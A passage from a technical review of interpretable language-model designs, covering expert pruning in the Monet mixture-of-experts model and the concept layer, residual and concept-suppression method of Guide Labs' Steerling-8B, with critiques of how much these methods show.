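| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 |

Removing the experts for Python, PHP or Lua almost eliminated the model's ability in that language and had little effect on the others. JavaScript had the most experts removed but was affected least, so its experts may have been less specialised, or other experts may have been able to replace them. The test had no baseline, so it is unclear how well pruning neurons in a dense model would have worked.

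One reason for the large drops may be that, without its Python experts, the model could no longer keep writing in Python. In the examples, it completed one Python function with code that looked like C, and another with commands for starting a web server. This is enough to make it fail every problem, even if it can still work out the solution. One of the removed experts responds to the quotation mark before ".format" or ".join", and another responds to "from" at the start of an import. Syntax like this differs between languages, whereas the knowledge needed for exam questions may overlap much more between subjects.

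### Whether the removed experts were monosemantic

Some of Monet's experts look monosemantic. One responds to the names of US states. Another responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian", while a different expert responds to the same letters in "Bay Area". But as the LessWrong post notes, Park and colleagues did not count how many experts are like this. Their selection rule also doesn't require an expert to be monosemantic. An expert qualifies for removal if it is more active on one subject than on the others.

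Several of the experts listed under a subject have little to do with it. One biology expert responds to "tort" in "tortoise", but also in "tortilla" and "torture". An economics expert responds mainly to "Obama" and to words beginning with "Ins", including "Insider trading" and "Inspector Morse". A mathematics expert responds to the name of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The same problem is clearer with the experts for toxic text. Park and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score each text's toxicity, then removed experts whose routing scores correlated with the toxicity scores. Removing the 4.1% of experts with a correlation above 0.1 left average benchmark performance at 47.8%. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 92.6% to 76.8%. Removing 14.4% of the experts reduced this share to 56.4% and benchmark performance to 46.7%.

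One of the four "toxic" experts shown responds to "diseases", "infections" and "cancers", mostly in claims about preventing or curing them. Its correlation with toxicity is above 0.3, so it is deleted even at the mildest setting, which removes experts above 0.2. Any resulting loss of medical ability would barely change an average over eight benchmarks. Another expert responds to both "idiot" and "idolatrous".

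Selecting experts by correlation is especially risky for shortcuts. Suppose a model like Monet had one expert for the hospital's marker and another for the disease, and the two features agreed in 90% of the X-rays. The disease expert would be active on 90% of the images with a marker and 10% of those without one. This nine-to-one ratio far exceeds the factor of two in Park and colleagues' rule, so using the rule to remove the marker's experts would also delete the disease expert, even though each is monosemantic. Scoring the experts on images in which the marker and the disease are independent would avoid this.

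Studies of other models have examined larger samples of experts, and their results are a reason not to generalise from Monet's best examples. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a manual inspection of the words that each of 8,192 small experts made more likely. About 15% of the experts were clearly monosemantic, with all ten of their top words in one category, and about 12% promoted very common tokens and fragments of words. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), three language models classified 2,041 experts by the tokens most associated with them. They labelled about half as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation and suffixes, and between 18% and 37% as specialising in topics.

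*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models by training small classifiers to detect a concept from one or more neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, classifiers using a single neuron inside an expert often did nearly as well as those using a larger group, whereas single-neuron classifiers did much worse in dense models. This suggests that one neuron can capture most of a concept, but not that deleting the neuron would leave everything else intact.

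Experts can also carry meaning jointly. *Interpretable by Construction*, a post by a researcher who is building on Monet, distinguishes between knowing which topics activate an expert and knowing what the expert computes. A commenter on the post gives the example of two units that mean "dog" and "cat" when active separately but "bird" when active together. Each would look monosemantic on texts about dogs or cats, but pruning the "dog" unit would make the network represent every bird as a cat. The researcher proposes looking for such codes by checking whether experts that often activate together do so in patterns that their separate activity doesn't explain.

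### Named concepts and an unlabelled remainder

Monet's experts have no names until somebody looks for them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite approach and trains individual neurons to represent named concepts. The company Guide Labs has applied a related idea to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), describes a layer between the main network and the final step that scores possible tokens. The main network produces a vector *h* for each token, and the new layer rewrites it as a sum:

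h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from labelled concepts. For each one, the model computes an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a learned direction. The second part, û, is computed the same way from unlabelled concepts. The *residual* ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û. The model has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones, according to *Can You See What's Inside?*, a technical article by the company Classmethod. The final step is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a token's score.

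No person could label over a trillion tokens, so Guide Labs trained a separate model to tag passages with concepts. Steerling-8B learns from these tags through a *concept loss*, which rewards it for detecting each tagged concept somewhere in the passage. Two more losses train only the unlabelled part:

- The *reconstruction loss* trains û to equal *h* minus the contribution of the tagged concepts, so that little is left for the residual.
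- The *independence loss* penalises covariance between k̂ and û, which discourages the unlabelled part from copying the labelled one.

These losses can conflict. If the tagging model misses a concept in a passage, the target for û still includes it, so the reconstruction loss encourages a second copy in the unlabelled part. The independence loss penalizes the copy only to the extent that it correlates with the original, and as in whitened layers, two parts can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's predicted concepts with the tagged ones.

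The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models trained with and without the layer and found that the reduction in performance from adding it did not grow with scale. They report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in data and design.

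### How much of the prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a token's score comes from the two concept parts by adding up the sizes of the contributions and ignoring their signs:

share = (|k̂ part| + |û part|) / (|k̂ part| + |û part| + |ε part|)

For Steerling-8B the average share is 87.6%. It rose with computation in smaller models, and that trend had predicted 91.5%.

This figure combines the labelled and unlabelled parts, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction passes through labelled concepts. The share could be 100% even if every prediction went through unlabelled concepts. The figure also ignores the signs of the contributions, which can hide the residual's influence. If the labelled part adds 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled part subtracts 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 90%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

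Guide Labs reports a more direct test in *Steerling-8B*, its announcement of the model: dropping the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the residual isn't responsible for most of the model's ability, but the unlabelled concepts could be. The developers themselves produced all of these figures.

A shortcut that nobody anticipated would probably end up in the unlabelled part. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts found there, including ones for British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode (garbled characters). These features can reveal where a text came from, as a hospital's marker does for an X-ray, so someone reading through the unlabelled concepts might discover such a shortcut. But the independence loss separates the unlabelled concepts only from the labelled ones, not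 from each other, so a shortcut could be spread over many unlabelled concepts.

### What happens when someone suppresses a concept

The residual can undo the removal of a concept whose activation is set to zero. Suppose that, along some direction, *h* has the value 10, with 3 from a concept for publishing, 5 from the unlabelled part and 2 from the residual. Setting the publishing concept to zero leaves 7. If the model then recomputes the residual as h − k̂ − û, the residual becomes 5 and the total is 10 again. The removal changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value or is absent.

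The residual is defined so that the three parts always add up to *h*. The layer therefore passes on everything the main network computed, except when training randomly drops some of the residual. An earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says the direct path from *h* to the output is removed. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) redraws the published design as a diagram and classifies it as a residual model, with an uninterrupted path from the first input to the output.

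Steerling-8B's own suppression method avoids the problem by not pruning the concept at all. It has two steps. The first subtracts a multiple of the concept's direction from the activations in the later layers of the main network. The second lowers the scores of tokens associated with the concept. If a_v is how strongly the concept's direction favours token *v*, the new score is

score_v − s · max(0, a_v)

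where *s* sets the strength. The maximum is there because simple subtraction would raise the score of any token with a negative a_v. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing by simple subtraction, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

Neither step depends on whether the concept is active. The second step lowers the score of a word like "journal" by the same amount everywhere, even in a story about somebody's diary, whereas pruning a publishing unit would change nothing in a text where the unit was already at zero. The step works like a penalty on a list of words, so a model could stop using those words and still use the concept to decide what to write. This matters for a shortcut that influences an answer without appearing in it.

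Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates concept suppression on harmful requests, including one that had led the model to write instructions for explosive devices. The company identifies the concepts that contributed most to the harmful output and then suppresses them. These examples show that the method can change what the model writes, but they are weak evidence about side effects because the developers chose them.

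Outsiders have been more sceptical. A post on GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't cause its decisions. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether replacing the predicted activations of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts with chosen values could correct medical errors. The paper's overall conclusion, stated in its title, is that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". Correcting an error differs from removing a feature because the model must also produce the right answer, but both depend on the named concept controlling the behaviour. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects its labelled concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, but accurate detection doesn't guarantee that control.
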